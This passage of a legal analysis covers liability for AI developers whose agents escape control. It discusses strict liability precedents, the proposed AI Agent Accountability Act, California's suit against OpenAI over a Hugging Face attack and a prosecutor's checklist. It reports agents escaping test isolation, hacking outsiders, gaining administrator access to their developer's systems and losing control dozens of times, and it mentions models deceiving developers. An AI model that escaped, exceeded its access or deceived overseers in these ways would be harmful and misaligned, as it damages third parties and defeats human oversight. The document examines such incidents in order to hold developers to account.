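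Courts are much less willing to accept strict liability when the penalty is severe. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man faced up to ten years in prison for owning an unregistered machine gun, and said he did not know his rifle could fire automatically. The statute contained no explicit knowledge requirement, but the Supreme Court required proof of knowledge, partly because the penalty was harsh.

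Due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment, sets another limit. Mondaq cites a 1999 appeals court decision that the Constitution generally forbids imprisonment without some personal blame, and that a "responsible relation" to the wrongdoer is not enough. In 2016, however, another court upheld three-month jail sentences for the owner of an Iowa egg company and his son, its chief operating officer. Both had pleaded guilty to minor offences after the company's eggs spread salmonella, although neither had known the eggs were contaminated. One of the two judges in the majority relied on a finding that the men had been negligent, and the third judge dissented.

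A fine like Park's would matter little to the head of an AI company, but a conviction can have other consequences. After three executives at OxyContin's maker pleaded guilty to an offence of this kind in 2007, the government barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years. An appeals court later told the government to justify the length of the ban.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026. According to MeriTalk, it has three main parts.

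The bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes hacking damage or loss. That wording requires the agent to be reckless, but software has no state of mind to examine. Hawley more sensibly describes the rule as covering users who deploy agents recklessly, and the statute should require recklessness by the operator.

A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. "Had reason to know" means that a developer could not escape liability by refusing to test its agent. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in July, so it could not plausibly deny knowing that they could hack. The trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable.

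The federal and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. This would be most useful if a missing safeguard counted as an offence before anyone was hacked. The drafters should state that it does, because an attempt or a conspiracy normally requires intent.

Hawley also wants higher criminal penalties, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He summed up his approach as "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability, and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes him as pushing for "strict developer liability". The bill is less strict. Suppose a developer isolates its test properly, hires outside experts to check it and watches the agents closely, but an agent escapes through a flaw nobody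 knew about. The developer would have to pay for the damage under strict liability, but it would probably owe nothing under this bill because its safeguards were reasonable.

The fault requirement makes the criminal penalties easier to defend. Murphy says the heads of AI companies should face prison if they develop AI irresponsibly, and courts would be more likely to accept prison for a reckless executive than for a blameless one. But "reasonable safeguards" is a vague standard for a crime. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by listing minimum precautions, such as cutting off internet access and monitoring agents continuously, and updating the list as the technology changes.

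### Objections and current status

Most of the Republicans at Hawley's hearing were more worried about China. Rick Scott of Florida said the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst of Iowa did not want it to fall behind, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Their concern has some basis, since the bill would be much easier to enforce against OpenAI than against a Chinese developer. Hawley answers that liability would make companies focus more on how they train and develop agents. A company that already takes proper care would also have less to fear from this bill than from strict liability.

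Bailey raised a different objection outside the hearing. He doubts that changing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could meet this objection by punishing anyone who recklessly releases a program that breaks into computers, whether or not it uses AI. Such a law might also cover security researchers who publish hacking tools, so it would need an exception for them.

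Ohm wants Congress to go further than the bill. According to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. He also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that people harmed by an agent's attack could sue. The Act already allows private suits, but a claimant has to prove a violation, which raises the same problem of intent.

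Other witnesses wanted Congress to act before anyone was hurt. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, proposed giving independent researchers the same access that a developer's employees have. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wanted developers to disclose their incident logs to outsiders.

The White House prefers voluntary promises. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out that a company could stop being morally bound. Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation to the hearing. OpenAI said that it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and that it was working with Congress on federal safety legislation.

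The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. The bill had not passed by November 9, when Dickinson Wright described it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a civil suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC, and up to 100 defendants he has not yet named. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law.

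Bonta alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were unpredictable, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its monitoring and isolation, and says its agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

OpenAI allegedly told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these incidents itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The incidents were not necessarily all attacks on outsiders, and some may have caused no harm. The trial would need to establish what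 happened in each.

Bonta is seeking injunctions, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against the two named companies, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the July attack, they would total about $88 million. An order changing how OpenAI runs tests would probably matter more to a company of its size than either sum.

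OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pointing to other labs may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it is not a defence in itself. It also gives Bonta reason to explain why he has not sued the others.

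Bonta and OpenAI disagree about how cooperative the company has been. Bonta says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet ruled on any of his claims.

It is unclear whether the public nuisance claim will succeed. California's courts have applied the doctrine broadly, and in 2017 an appeals court largely upheld a ruling that made three companies pay to remove lead paint from homes. The state had to prove that those companies knew of the danger when they promoted the paint, so Bonta will need evidence of what OpenAI knew. Oklahoma's highest court took a narrower view in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. OpenAI will probably argue that a few break-ins, however serious, did not interfere with a right common to the public.

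### Why a state might sue instead of prosecuting

Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to hack Hugging Face. A misleading statement can break that law if it was likely to deceive the public, even if the company believed it. But if he claims that a practice was unlawful because it broke a hacking statute, he has to prove a breach of that statute, including any knowledge it requires. His claims about misleading statements and unfair testing therefore look safer.

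The standard of proof is also lower than in a criminal trial. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that companies have no right to a jury in government suits for penalties under this law, so a judge will probably decide most of the case. If the judge misreads the law, Bonta can appeal. In a criminal case, American prosecutors normally cannot appeal an acquittal, so the ElcomSoft case ended when the jury acquitted the company.

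Finally, Bonta can ask the court to supervise OpenAI's future tests. A criminal court can impose similar conditions on a company as part of probation, but only after a conviction.

The disadvantage of a civil case is that it may look like a business expense, because nobody goes to prison and the company may settle without admitting anything. If the evidence showed that a manager had knowingly let an agent keep attacking outsiders, a civil penalty would be too mild, and prosecutors should take over.

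### Investigations and penalties so far

Florida's investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting became criminal, separately from the state's civil suit, but the state does not appear to have filed charges. Under Florida law, someone who helps or encourages a crime can be guilty of it only if they intended it to happen. Prosecutors would therefore have to prove much more than that ChatGPT gave the gunman useful answers. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. If such warnings exist, they could help prove recklessness, but they would not show that anyone intended the shooting.

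A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. It does not appear to have announced a complaint or a settlement. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, although some of the experts who spoke to Johnson suggested that it could fine developers by treating agents' hacks as such a practice. The agency would normally have to obtain an order first and seek penalties if the company broke it.

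There is also no sign of a first penalty under SB 53, the California law on frontier AI safety that took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 in the OpenAI case. But a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. SB 53 is not one of the two statutes on the first page of Bonta's complaint, but he might still be able to use it if OpenAI broke its own published framework.

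French prosecutors searched the Paris offices of X in February 2026 as part of a criminal investigation that covers sexual images and Holocaust denial produced by its chatbot, Grok. Those are established offences in France, so prosecutors don't need a new legal theory about autonomous agents. They would still have to connect the company or its managers to what Grok produced.

British Columbia, which is suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, has also asked for changes to Canada's Criminal Code, which only the federal Parliament can amend. Under the current Code, failing to act can be criminal negligence only if the law imposed a duty to act, and OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn the police. Parliament could create a duty to report credible threats and punish companies that deliberately ignore it. If the duty were too broad, companies might report thousands of harmless users to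 avoid prosecution. A new offence could not apply to the Tumbler Ridge shooting because Canada's constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

### A checklist for choosing a first case

A prosecutor, regulator or attorney general who can choose between several incidents should ask these questions before filing:

1. **Do the words of the law cover what happened?** A case that needs a strained reading, as Gold and Schifreen's did, may end with a ruling that helps later defendants.
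2. **Whose state of mind must you prove?** Name the person and the document that shows what he knew. If you cannot, look for a civil claim that does not require it.
3. **Had something similar happened before?** A developer's second escape is a better case than its first, especially if managers discussed the first one in writing.
4. **Which precaution was missing?** "The test had an unmonitored route to the internet" is easier to prove than "the company had a bad safety culture".
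5. **Who was hurt, and how?** A hospital that had to turn patients away is a better witness than a website that lost some statistics.
6. **Do you have the logs?** Send a preservation demand before announcing an investigation, and do not rely on the developer's own summary.
7. **Is this the right defendant?** The engineer who was watching the screen may be the easiest person to convict, but the people who designed the test may deserve more of the blame.
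8. **Can you make the result stick?** Prefer a developer with staff, assets or customers in your jurisdiction, and conduct that took place there.
9. **What exactly do you want the court to order?** Ask for something that an inspector can check, such as isolated networks and outside audits, and decide in advance how you will count violations.
10. **What happens if you lose?** If an acquittal would discourage other prosecutors for years, bring a civil case first or wait for stronger facts.
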